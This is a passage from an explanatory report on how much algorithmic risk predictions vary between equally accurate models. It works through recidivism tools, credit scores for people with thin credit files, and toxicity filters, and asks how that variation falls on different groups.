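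This explanation is doubtful because a model can shift its estimates for a whole group only if its features let it identify that group, and race may not have been a feature. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used 18 features, as did Marx and colleagues, whose printed models do not include race. If Watson-Daniels and colleagues also left race out, a Hispanic and a white defendant with the same record would always get the same estimate. It is then hard to see how almost every Hispanic defendant could be ambiguous when half of the white defendants were not.

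If race was included, however, one model should have been able to move all the Hispanic defendants, who make up 8% of the data. Yet Watson-Daniels and colleagues found no single model that could move more than 5.4% of the data, though they may have missed a larger shift because they limited each run of their optimisation program to ten minutes. The 98% figure is the strongest evidence in these data that small groups fare worse, but someone should replicate it before anyone relies on it.

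If it is right, almost any Hispanic defendant's estimated risk could be, for example, 30% or 50%, depending on which acceptable model the court adopted. The difference matters most if officials read the percentage itself, or if a cut-off lies between the two values. With a cut-off of 60%, neither estimate would make that defendant "high risk".

### Retraining without looking for dissent

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on random resamples, as they had with the Adult data, and measured how often two of them gave the same prediction. They did not search for models with conflicting predictions. They used a version of the file with 6,167 people and 404 features, predicted rearrest within two years, and compared white defendants with everyone else.

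For random forests, the two groups had practically identical self-consistency. The Wasserstein distance between them was 0.007, compared with 0.127 for men and women in the Adult data. Yet predictions in both groups were very unstable. About half of all defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, which makes their predictions nearly as arbitrary as a coin flip, regardless of race.

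The results for three kinds of model show how much this depends on which method the developer chooses. "Unstable" again means a self-consistency below 0.75.

| Kind of model | Unstable, non-white | Unstable, white | Error rate, non-white | Error rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 23% | 22% | 33% | 33% |
| Random forest | 54% | 54% | 37% | 36% |
| Decision tree | 62% | 64% | 39% | 38% |

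Switching from a decision tree to logistic regression reduces the share of unstable predictions by about 40 percentage points, while the gap between the racial groups never exceeds two points. Logistic regression is also the most accurate of the three models, so a developer would have good reason to prefer it.

Random forests seem to be unstable here because they fit the particular people in each sample too closely. They correctly classified around 95% of the people they were trained on, but only about 64% of new people. Logistic regression correctly classified a little over 70% of the people it was trained on and 67% of new people. Much of the instability in the headline result is therefore avoidable, though more than a fifth of defendants still had unstable predictions under the best method.

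The published comparison between white and non-white defendants cannot rule out a problem for Hispanic defendants, who make up only about one in eight of the non-white group. If 80% of Hispanic defendants and about 50% of the other non-white defendants had unstable predictions from the random forests, the non-white average would still be 54%.

Models can be equally stable for two groups and still treat them differently. On average, the random forests predicted rearrest for 48% of non-white defendants and 35% of white defendants. Among people with stable predictions, the gap was wider, at 46% and 21%. Retraining would leave most of that difference in place. It could reflect differences in offending, differences in policing, or both, and measuring self-consistency can't show which.

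### Why the results differ

| Group | People in the filtered file | Marx and colleagues: ambiguity, violent rearrest | Watson-Daniels and colleagues: ambiguity, any rearrest | Cooper and colleagues: unstable, any rearrest (random forests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,175 | 72.9% | 39% | 54% (all non-white defendants) |
| White | 2,103 | 37.2% | 49% | 54% |
| Hispanic | 509 | not reported | 98% | counted as non-white |
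| Asian, Native American, other | 385 | not reported | not reported | counted as non-white |

The studies' methods differ most in whether they search for models that disagree or sample models. Marx and colleagues used both methods to predict any rearrest. Their search found conflicting predictions for 44% of defendants. They then trained 1,100 logistic regression models with different settings, much as a developer might, and the competing models among them gave conflicting predictions for only 10%. Both methods used the same data and 1% tolerance, so most of the conflicts found by the search came from models that ordinary training would have been unlikely to produce.

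Watson-Daniels and colleagues' results show a similar contrast. For 51.4% of defendants, at least one competing model could move the risk estimate by 20 points, but the program found no single model that did so for more than 5.4% of defendants. The higher figure combines the effects of many models, and a court would use only one.

A worst-case measure and an average can rank two groups in opposite orders. For example, among 100 competing models, one model might differ from the other 99 for 73% of defendants in the first group, while the models split evenly for 37% of defendants in the second and agree on everyone else. Ambiguity could then be 73% in the first group and 37% in the second, but average pairwise disagreement would be only about 1.5% in the first and 19% in the second. Retraining would change predictions much less often in the first group, even though its ambiguity is higher.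 Marx and colleagues' figures by race come only from the search, so they don't show whether African-American defendants would also face more disagreement on average.

Results also depend on whether a study measures changes in predictions or in risk estimates. Marx and colleagues would count a change from 49% to 51% because it crosses the cut-off, but not one from 80% to 60%. Watson-Daniels and colleagues would count only the second change because they measure how far the risk estimate moves. A group whose scores cluster around the cut-off can therefore look unstable when a study measures predictions and stable when it measures risk estimates.

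The two studies also put different defendants near the cut-off, because they predicted different things. Nearly half of the people in the filtered file were arrested again, but only about one in nine were arrested for a violent crime. Someone with a 45% chance of any arrest is borderline in the first task, while in the second, after the copying, the borderline cases are people with about an 11% chance of a violent arrest. There is no reason to expect the same racial group to have the most borderline cases in both.

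Which measure matters to a defendant depends on how the court gets its model. If a developer trains one model in good faith without considering alternatives, Cooper and colleagues measured the defendant's exposure to chance. The worst case matters if someone could choose among models to get a particular result, or if a defendant wants to argue that the evidence also supports a different prediction.

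### A milder result from Catalonia

The Florida records are old and flawed, and rearrest is a poor measure of reoffending because police arrest some groups more readily than others. Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a system in daily use that has supported decisions about parole and prison conditions in Catalonia, Spain, since 2009. Their data cover 17,542 releases from prison between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each person. They counted people as reoffenders only if they returned to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release.

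Singh and Castillo's models were scoring systems that add whole-number points. They required that a worse record could never lower a score, and that more progress in rehabilitation could never raise it. They searched from ten random seeds for models with an error rate within one percentage point of the best found and small gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The search produced 78 models, which they tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

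Singh and Castillo derived a lower bound on average self-consistency, which shows how much the models could have disagreed. Their basic scoring systems, before the search for smaller gaps between groups, were wrong about 35% of the people in the test. If the 78 models had the same average error rate, the bound would be about 0.54, hardly better than coin flips. The actual value was 0.91. It also stayed well above the bound when they loosened the tolerance to five percentage points and when they drew smaller sets of 5 to 25 models.

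All 78 models agreed on seven in ten prisoners, so the choice of model made no difference to those prisoners. Because all the disagreement was about the other three in ten, their average self-consistency must have been about 0.7, which corresponds to a split of roughly 64 models to 14.

The predictions on which all 78 models agreed were sometimes wrong. Given the average error rate of 35%, at least one prisoner in ten must have received the same wrong prediction from every model.

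Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have reduced the disagreement by excluding many models that accuracy alone would have allowed. Marx and colleagues' results suggest that a fairness requirement alone may not be enough. When they selected the competing models with the smallest accuracy gap between African-American defendants and everyone else, 102 models were still practically tied.

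The Catalan study provides less evidence about small groups. Agreement was well above the theoretical minimum in every group, but that minimum is so low that agreement could still differ considerably between groups. Women account for only 655 of the 17,542 releases. If their share was the same in 2019, the test included about 70 women, and Singh and Castillo urge caution about the smaller groups. They did not compare prisoners by race or ethnicity.

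They also distinguish between "procedural" multiplicity, which is how much the models from a particular training process disagree, and "existential" multiplicity, which is whether any acceptable model would flip a person's prediction. Their 91% agreement figure measures procedural multiplicity. Even if all 78 models agreed about a prisoner, a 79th model that was just as accurate might give the opposite prediction. To find out how many prisoners this applies to, researchers would have to search for such a model for each prisoner, as Marx and colleagues did in Florida.

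## Credit scores for people with short credit histories

The models in the studies of defendants and prisoners used the same kinds of facts about everyone. But lenders often have 20 years of records on one applicant and six months on another, and a prediction based on the shorter record can stay wrong however many times the lender retrains its model.

Three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) keep credit files in the United States. A file covers loans and credit cards, with their balances, limits and late payments, as well as applications for credit, debts in collection and bankruptcies. It leaves out income, spending, interest rates and "alternative" financial products, among other things, according to Nelson's *Innovative Uses of Credit Bureau Data* (2021). Scoring companies such as FICO and VantageScore turn the file into a number that ranks people by their risk of falling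 seriously behind on a debt. According to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025), payment history makes up 35% of a FICO score, amounts owed 30%, length of history 15%, and new credit and variety of accounts 10% each.

### Who has a thin file

Everyone starts adult life without a credit file. Immigrants usually have to start again, even if they have a credit history in their home country, according to a report published by Experian. Some people pay for everything in cash or borrow only from lenders that don't report to the bureaus. Others once had credit and stopped using it, so their records went stale.

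The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated in 2015 that 25.9 million American adults had no credit file in 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) cut that figure to 13.5 million. The original data had left out people whose files contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of them should have been counted as having a file but no score.

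| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| File too stale to score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| File with too little in it to score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Scored | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

In 2020, the latest year counted, about 7 million adults had no credit file and about 25 million had a file but no score. Most of the unscored files had no recent activity, so the problem also affects people who aren't new to credit. The Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Adopt Alternative Credit Scores* (2026) still gives the older 11% figure.

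Many more people have a file that is thin but long enough to score. One missed payment matters more for them because they have fewer other payments to offset it. Suppose a lender expects people to miss one payment in 50, and gives that expectation as much weight as 50 observed payments. For someone with six recorded payments, a single miss raises the estimated rate by 1/56, or 1.8 percentage points. For someone with 240 recorded payments, it raises the rate by 1/290, or 0.3 points. The miss could be a sign of money trouble, or the bill could have gone to an old address. A long file often shows which is more likely, but with a short file, people in either situation get the same low score.

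A debt collector may report an unpaid phone bill to a credit bureau, but years of paid ones usually don't count towards a traditional credit score. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. They found that the most common serious delinquencies in early adulthood were unpaid phone, television, electricity or gas bills.

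### How well scores predict default

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested whether a credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default equally well for different groups. They used TransUnion files on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, linked to property deeds, information on mortgage lenders and a marketing database. They inferred from names and addresses whether each person belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and defined "low-income" as the bottom quarter of mortgage applicants by estimated income.

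Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at people's other debts, such as car loans and credit cards. They counted someone as defaulting if any of these was at least 90 days overdue within two years of the mortgage application. This is an imperfect substitute, because among people who got a mortgage and fell behind on it, only 35% also fell 90 days behind on another debt.

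They measured a score's precision mainly by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who later defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Mortgage applicants | AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.863 | 14% |
| Minority | 0.805 | 20% |
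| Higher income | 0.868 | 13% |
| Low income | 0.787 | 21% |

The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes. A second method, based on a model of how lenders decide, gave gaps of 5% and 10%. The gap is larger when measured by misranked pairs. The score misranked about 40% more pairs among minority applicants than among others, and about 60% more among low-income applicants than among those with higher incomes.

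### Whether the model or the file is at fault

Blattner and Nelson considered two explanations, which they call modelling bias and data bias. Neither necessarily raises or lowers scores consistently, so "bias" here means something different from the distortion in arrest records.

Modelling bias arises when a better way of fitting the model would close the gap. For example, the groups might follow different patterns, but the law stops the developer from using race to fit them separately. Or the majority might dominate the training data, so the model fits the minority less closely. Data bias arises when the credit files contain less useful information about one group, which no method of fitting can fix.

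To separate the two, they trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 23% of whom were from minorities. Random forests and boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees) used 219 facts from each file, and logistic regression used 35. The table shows the difference in AUC between non-minority and minority applicants.

| Training method | Random forest | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
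|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| One model, both groups weighted equally | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.048 |

None of the attempted fixes did much to narrow the gap between the groups. Boosted trees predicted default better for minority applicants (0.840) than VantageScore did for everyone else (0.829), but they improved predictions for both groups, so the gap remained. The separate models relied on similar facts in similar ways, which suggests that one rule fits both groups. The minority's small share of the data seems to matter very little here, unlike in the experiment with an artificial minority, where a small share was harmful because the groups followed different rules.

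The contents of the files mattered much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less precise for people with a serious past default (0.72, against 0.82 for those with no default) and for people who had never had a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file by thickness, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. Differences in the mix of file types explained 46% of the AUC gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

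Thin files probably account for less of the minority gap than past defaults do. Repeating the calculation from the published shares with one characteristic at a time attributes roughly a third of the gap to past defaults and less than a tenth to file thickness. Minority applicants were no more likely than others to have a thin file without defaults (14% versus 15%), but more than twice as likely to have a thin file with a serious default (24% versus 11%). This comparison understates the effect of very short files, because "thin" here covers anyone with fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history.

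A short credit file also makes a default harder to interpret. One of the most influential variables in Blattner and Nelson's models was the share of a person's accounts that had ever been delinquent. One late payment raises that share from 0 to 100% for someone with one account, but from 0 to 8% for someone with 12.

The rest of the gap was largest among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some defaults never reached the bureaus, but adding payday-loan records didn't narrow the gap. They think a first default may be harder to predict for people whose incomes are less secure.

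Bakker and colleagues' linked records also point to early missed payments. About 91% of Americans have a credit file by age 30, with little difference by race or parental income. But at that age, 73% of Black people had been at least 90 days late on a debt in the previous four years, compared with 36% of white people. The average score in 2020 was 621 for Black people and 719 for white people.

They also found that the scores consistently understated the average risk for Black borrowers. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people became delinquent within four years, compared with 47% of white people. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that noise alone can produce such a pattern. When a score is weak evidence of risk, people with the same score still differ in ways that reflect their groups' different averages. Bakker and colleagues note that a later version of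 Blattner and Nelson's paper found no such error among mortgage applicants. A more precise score would not raise everyone's rating, since some people with thin files are riskier than their scores suggest.

### What a more precise score would change

To estimate what this noise costs applicants, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender. The lender sees two signals of an applicant's creditworthiness: the credit score (s₁) and everything else (s₂), such as the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Each signal equals the person's true creditworthiness plus random noise. The lender combines them with the average for the applicant's group (μ):

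estimate = (h₀μ + h₁s₁ + h₂s₂) ÷ (h₀ + h₁ + h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the precisions of the signals (one divided by the variance of the noise), and h₀ is larger when members of the group are more alike. The lender approves everyone whose estimate is above a cut-off.

The noise in minority applicants' scores had an estimated standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. If the score were the only signal, the lender would put 98% of the weight on a non-minority applicant's score and 2% on the group's average. For a minority applicant, the weights would be 87% and 13%, so a strong applicant would lose more from being in a group with a lower average. The model assumes the lender knows how noisy each group's scores are. A real lender is not allowed to use race, but it can see that an applicant has little credit history.

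American regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. Blattner and Nelson used these extra loans to estimate how much lenders know about applicants. If ten extra loans lead to three extra defaults, the borrowers who only just qualified have a default rate of 30%. A rate well above the average borrower's implies that the lender is good at telling applicants apart, and a similar rate implies that it has little useful information.

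They then used the model to simulate what would happen if minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's. Approvals of minority applicants rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, closing about half of the gap with other applicants, 54.5% of whom were approved. The rate of mistaken refusals fell from 9.7% to 6.0%, and that of mistaken approvals from 14.1% to 5.1%. Approvals can rise while bad loans fall because the lender in the model can reset its cut-off so that it still breaks even.

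Low-income applicants gained much less. Their approval rate rose by only 0.8 percentage points, against a gap of almost 18, and mistaken refusals increased from 6.2% to 8.6%. Their scores were only about 1.2 times as noisy as those of higher-income applicants, but their true risks were much more alike, which makes them harder to rank even with a good score. This result is also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to low-income applicants. The claim that equal precision would halve the disparity in approvals holds only for minority applicants, and it depends on simplifying assumptions such as perfect competition between lenders.

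### When every model makes the same mistake

All of this can happen even when models give the same predictions. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan with the credit file described earlier, a single six-month-old card, and none has missed a payment. Of these, 700 would repay the loan and 300 would not. The lender approves people whose chance of repaying is at least 80%.

If the lender has the outcomes of 10,000 earlier borrowers with the same credit file, its estimate of their repayment rate will rarely be more than one percentage point away from 70%. A hundred retrained models would therefore refuse all 1,000 applicants, including the 700 who would have repaid.

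Now suppose the lender can also see rent payments. Of the 600 applicants who always paid on time, 90% would repay the loan. Of the 400 who sometimes paid late, 40% would.

| Facts in the file | Applicants approved | Mistaken refusals | Mistaken approvals | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card only | 0 | 700 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Credit card and rent | 600 | 160 | 60 | 1.00 |

The number of mistakes falls from 700 to 220, while self-consistency is perfect in both cases. A test based on retraining would therefore detect neither the original harm nor the improvement. Searching for a model that disagrees, as Marx and colleagues did, would not help much either. It might find one that approves all 1,000 applicants, but no model can separate the 700 from the 300 when their files are identical. The uncertainty is aleatoric until someone records another fact about the applicants.

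Thin files can still cause models to disagree near the cut-off, but Blattner and Nelson didn't measure how often retraining would change a decision, so we can't tell from their results whether minority applicants receive more arbitrary predictions. Scores from different developers do vary. The correlation between VantageScore and the predictions of Blattner and Nelson's boosted trees was 0.76, low enough that lenders using the two could reach conflicting decisions on many applicants.

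Whether a person has a credit score can also depend on which score a lender uses. Toh (2026) explains in *Building Credit with Rent Data* that a FICO score requires an account with at least six months of history, while a VantageScore requires only one month. Someone whose first card is three months old could therefore have a VantageScore but no FICO score. Since July 2025, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee a large share of American mortgages, has let lenders choose between the older "Classic" FICO score and VantageScore 4.0. VantageScore 4.0 was still in a pilot phase in July 2026, according to an Urban Institute paper quoted by Ellman (2026). If lenders adopt it widely, some applicants' results will depend on which score their lender happens to use.

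### Outcomes that lenders never see

The lender in the example knew the outcomes of people with files that lenders normally refuse, which real lenders often don't. Selective labels are outcomes that a developer can observe only for cases that an earlier decision allowed through. A lender finds out when it has approved someone who doesn't repay, and can correct its model, but it doesn't find out when it has refused someone who would have repaid.

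The refusal also keeps the applicant's file thin, because without a loan there are no monthly payments to record. The next lender then faces the same uncertainty. Blattner and Nelson call this "hysteresis", meaning that past differences in access to credit can persist through the credit records they produce. Retraining on the lender's own data can't break the cycle, because each new version still learns only from approved borrowers.

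If a few people with thin credit files get loans, they may be a misleading sample, for example because a loan officer knew them or a parent guaranteed the debt. If they repay unusually well, a model trained on them will be too optimistic about everyone else with a similar file. The model may instead be too pessimistic if the lender accepted them only because they agreed to very high interest rates.

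Blattner and Nelson recover many of the missing outcomes by using other debts, but this works less well for people with the least credit. In the two years after applying, 9% of refused applicants had no credit account of any kind, compared with 0.3% of successful ones. Among people refused a loan to buy a home, the figure was 13%.

By age 30, 91% of people have a credit file, but early differences in scores last. In Bakker and colleagues' data, the gap between the average scores of Black and white people was 95 points at age 25 and 92 points at age 60. Some people never borrow. In an abstract on his Chicago Booth page, Nelson and two co-authors estimate that lending to most of today's non-borrowers would be worthwhile if lenders had full information about them. They find that requiring bureaus to remove defaults from credit records sooner would help people out of this "no history trap", but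 would also drive some other borrowers out of the market.

### Rent, utility bills and bank accounts

The most direct remedy is to record payments that people already make. VantageScore 4.0 and a newer FICO score, 10T, can use rent, utility and phone payments. But a score can include rent only if someone reports it. The CFPB estimated in 2022 that bureaus received rent records for about 2% of adults in rented homes. Toh cites a TransUnion survey that put the share at 13% of renters in 2025, although the figures may not be comparable.

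An Urban Institute study found that reporting rent raised the share of tenants with a VantageScore by 12 percentage points, according to GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must-Have Amenity for Credit-Conscious Renters* (2025). The study found no statistically significant effect on whether tenants reached a "prime" score of 661 or more, which leads to cheaper credit, but its sample was too small to detect a moderate effect.

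Toh used a 2024 national survey to estimate who might gain from rent reporting. About 60% of renters rated their credit as fair or worse, or gave no rating. Those who had not fallen behind on rent made up 43% of all renters, and reporting could improve their scores substantially. Those who had fallen behind made up another 17%, and they might gain little or even lose. These are upper limits because Toh had to treat a low or missing rating as a sign of a thin file, and some people with low scores have long files full of missed payments.

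The outcome for the 17% depends largely on whether landlords report late payments. Many programmes report only on-time payments, which protects tenants but gives lenders less information. In the example, rent records helped because they separated tenants who always paid on time from those who didn't. If a bureau receives records only of on-time payments, a missing month could mean that the tenant paid late or that nobody sent a report.

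Reporting late payments can help some people borrow, but it could leave others without a home. NCLC's *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2022) warns that many landlords will not accept a tenant with any record of late rent.

Bank-account data could cover more of a person's finances. The Federal Reserve matches parts of a traditional credit score with facts from a current account, such as overdrafts for missed debt payments and the account's age for the length of credit history. PYMNTS's *Fed Governor Points Lenders Toward Second-Chance Borrowers* reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in September 2026 that such data could help people with little or poor credit history. The Federal Reserve is more wary of non-financial facts, such as a person's type of phone or social media posts, which may predict repayment without any obvious connection to it.

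More data won't necessarily close the gap between groups. Blattner and Nelson report in the abstract of a later version of their paper that adding non-traditional bureau data did not eliminate it. People who are paid in cash or have no bank account may remain hard to assess. Even for people who have a score, it may not be enough to get a mortgage. The Congressional Research Service notes that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also require records of at least three credit accounts or four other regular payments.

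The Federal Reserve also warns that many models using alternative data have not yet been through a full business cycle. A regular income and a healthy bank balance may predict repayment well while jobs are plentiful but much less well in a recession. Retraining on records from the same good years would not reveal that weakness, because every version of the model would share it.

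## Toxicity filters and text about minorities

A short comment can give a model as little information as a short credit file. The same sentence may be an insult between strangers and a joke between friends, and the words alone often don't show which. Online platforms receive more comments than people can read, so many use toxicity filters to flag abusive ones. These filters silence authors when they flag harmless comments and leave the targets of abuse unprotected when they miss abusive ones.

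### Forty versions of one filter

To imitate a company looking for a good filter, Gomez and colleagues compared eight popular toxicity filters from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and chose the most accurate. Its developers had built it on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained it on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about demographic groups. Gomez and colleagues retrained this filter 40 times on the same 4,601 statements, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions they considered equally good.

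They then repeated the experiment with the runner-up model to check whether the result depended on one model. They used 100,000 online comments from the Jigsaw dataset and kept 16 of 20 versions of the model. The table shows how both sets of filters did on four English datasets, using figures Gomez and colleagues published in June 2024.

| Test data | ToxiGen filters (35): arbitrariness rate | ToxiGen filters: pairwise disagreement | Jigsaw filters (16): arbitrariness rate | Jigsaw filters: pairwise disagreement |
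|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| DynaHate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 35.7% | 8.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| HateExplain | 31.9% | 8.0% | 29.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 6.9% |

For the ToxiGen filters, the arbitrariness rate is about four times the pairwise disagreement because most splits were lopsided. At least one filter differed from the rest on 34.2% of texts. On those texts, about a quarter of all pairs of filters disagreed (8.3 ÷ 34.2), as they would if 30 filters gave one label and 5 gave the other. The real splits must have varied, and the same two figures would also result if the filters split almost evenly on 14% of texts and a single filter differed from the rest on another 20%.

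A platform that replaced one ToxiGen filter with another would therefore change its decision on about one text in 12. The one-in-three figure is the share of texts for which at least one of the 34 alternatives would reverse the decision. Because that share rises with the number of models, it exaggerates the difference between the two sets of filters. The Jigsaw filters were only slightly more consistent when measured by pairwise disagreement.

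Many decisions that didn't change between versions were wrong. The downloaded ToxiGen filter correctly classified 83% of ToxiGen statements but only 58% of DynaHate texts. Calling every DynaHate text harmless would score about 56%. If the retrained versions did equally badly there, any two of them disagreed on about 8% of the texts and were both wrong on about 38%. Gomez and colleagues had chosen versions with similar errors on the training data, which doesn't guarantee that they work on other data.

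### Whom the text is about

Among the ToxiGen filters, the arbitrariness rate was about 35% for anti-LGBTQ text and about 30% for misogynist or misandrist text. The gap was wider among the Jigsaw filters, where the rate for racist text was more than twice the rate for misogynist or misandrist text. Gomez and colleagues regard any such difference as discrimination under human-rights principles.

The results by group combine all four datasets, which could explain part of the difference. With the Jigsaw filters, the arbitrariness rate ranged from 15% on ToxiGen to 30% on HateExplain. If a larger share of the racist text came from HateExplain, that text would have a higher rate even if race made no difference within any dataset. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare groups within each dataset.

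The groups here are the people whom the text targets. The experiment shows that the treatment of text about some groups depends more on the random seed. It can't show that a gay or Black user's posts are more likely to get an arbitrary decision, because a language model generated the ToxiGen statements.

Who an arbitrary decision harms depends on whether the text is abusive. If it is, chance determines whether the target is protected. If the text is a harmless remark about being gay, the filter may wrongly flag it and harm the author, who may well be gay. The published rates combine abusive and harmless text, so they don't show which problem is more common. Measuring the harm to minority speakers would require posts whose authors' identities are known.

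Ganesh and colleagues found a much larger gap in their 2024 paper, which also included the experiment with photographs of faces. They classified Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw data with each of 25 public versions of BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa. The versions differed only in random seed. Ambiguity was about 30% for comments that mentioned Christianity and about 68% for those that mentioned Muslims.

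These figures are also sensitive to single models whose predictions differ from the rest. If each of the 25 models independently differed from the majority 1.4% of the time, ambiguity would be 30%, and a rate of 4.5% would raise it to 68%. Two models would then disagree only about 3% and 9% of the time, respectively, but the ratio between the groups would be about three to one, which is larger than the ambiguity figures suggest.

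The seeds also had more influence than in Gomez and colleagues' experiment, where every filter started from the same trained language model and the seed affected only the last stage of training. In Ganesh and colleagues' experiment, the underlying language models were trained separately, each from its own random start. Their result may be better evidence of the effect of replacing the underlying language model than of retraining a filter.

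### Why some text divides the filters

Gomez and colleagues suggest that implicit abuse, which insults a group without slurs or swearing, may cause more arbitrary decisions. Their evidence is that the filters within each set often disagreed on Social Bias Frames, where most of the abuse is implicit. But most of the abuse in ToxiGen is implicit too, and the filters in both sets disagreed least on it, even the Jigsaw filters, which had not trained on it. Implicit abuse may still make decisions more arbitrary, but this comparison doesn't establish that it does.

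Another test by Gomez and colleagues gives better evidence that unfamiliar text matters. They ran the filters on WikiDetox, a set of Wikipedia comments in the Jigsaw data. Across all the retrained versions, the arbitrariness rate was 26.5% for the ToxiGen filters and 4.7% for the Jigsaw filters. Pairwise disagreement was 6.3% and 1.3%, respectively.

Definitions of toxicity also differ between datasets. Jigsaw's includes any comment rude enough to make someone leave a discussion, whereas DynaHate's covers only abuse aimed at characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. A filter trained on one definition has no good basis for judging comments that only the other covers. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), for example, a hate-speech classifier caught only 16% of the comments that human raters had marked as toxic in a large collection of online discussions.

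Having few examples about a group is another possible cause. ToxiGen has about the same number of statements for every target group, and the filters trained on it had smaller gaps between groups than the Jigsaw filters. Gomez and colleagues suggest that balanced data may spread arbitrary decisions more evenly. But the two sets of filters also had different starting models, definitions of toxicity and amounts of data, so balance may not be the reason. The balanced data didn't make the filters more stable overall.

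Some of the instability may come from the labels, since disagreement among annotators pushes scores towards the middle. The filters' predictions differed more from one another on sentences the annotators had disagreed about, even though the filters were trained only on the majority label.

The filters also disagreed on sentences that all annotators had labeled the same way. Gomez and colleagues conclude that models add their own arbitrariness in cases that are obvious to people. But agreement among only a few annotators is weak evidence that a case is obvious, and ToxiGen and HateExplain used three per text. If one person in five would dispute a label, three randomly chosen annotators will still be unanimous 52% of the time. The WikiDetox result is stronger evidence because at least eight people judged each comment.

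*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, describes how identity terms become false signals of toxicity if they appear too often in abusive training examples. If the word "Muslim" raises a harmless comment's score from 0.1 to 0.5, whether a filter flags the comment can depend on the random seed. If the word raises the score to 0.9, every version of the filter will flag the comment, and the error becomes a consistent bias. This mechanism could explain Ganesh and colleagues' result for comments about Muslims, but they did not test it.

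### Different vendors, different decisions

Most platforms don't train their own filters, so their decisions depend on which vendor they choose. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems: two moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity scorer.

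The study used more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates such as "All [group] are [phrase]", with the names of 125 groups filling the first slot. Most of the sentences were hateful, and some added a call for harm. Because every group appeared in the same sentences, any difference in scores between groups had to come from the groups' names.

The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Perspective API to 0.94 with Mistral's moderation service. The systems also ranked groups differently. OpenAI's moderation service gave hateful sentences about "woke people" an average score of 0.42, the lowest of the seven systems. It gave the same sentences about Christians 0.81, above the scores from GPT-4o (0.59) and Claude (0.64).

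The systems' scores differed most on sentences that praised a group but used a slur for it. When the slur was anti-Black, Claude scored these sentences from 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them from 0.02 to 0.14. Evidently, Claude treated the slur as hateful in any context, while the OpenAI service gave more weight to the friendly words around it.

Scores varied least for hateful sentences about sexual orientation, gender and race, and most for those about education and special-interest groups. So the scores were not most inconsistent for text about minorities, at least when it was openly hateful. One reason is that scores for the first three topics were high, which left less room for them to differ.

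Differences in scores don't always mean different decisions, because each system has its own cut-off. Fasching and Lelkes infer that OpenAI's service flags text above about 0.40 and Mistral's above about 0.63. OpenAI's service would therefore flag text with a score of 0.5, but Mistral's would not.

Disagreement between vendors differs from disagreement between seeds. Vendors use different training data and definitions of hate speech, and a platform may have a good reason to prefer one, such as a policy of removing slurs in every context. It can also test several systems on its own posts before choosing. A platform has no comparable reason to prefer one seed, and with only one trained filter, it can't see how filters trained with other seeds would have classified the same posts. Fasching and Lelkes also didn't establish that the seven systems were equally accurate, so the systems may not count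 as competing models.

A user may not care about this distinction. If a post stays up on one platform and is removed from another because they bought different filters, the outcome is just as hard to predict. But the outcome is at least stable on each platform, and someone can ask the platform to justify its choice.

### Repeated runs and reworded policies

Google is withdrawing Perspective API, and platforms are turning to language models that receive the moderation policy as written instructions. A platform can then change its rules by editing those instructions, without retraining the model. Researchers outside the company that built such a model usually can't retrain it with new random seeds, so they look for instability by repeating the same request or rewording it.

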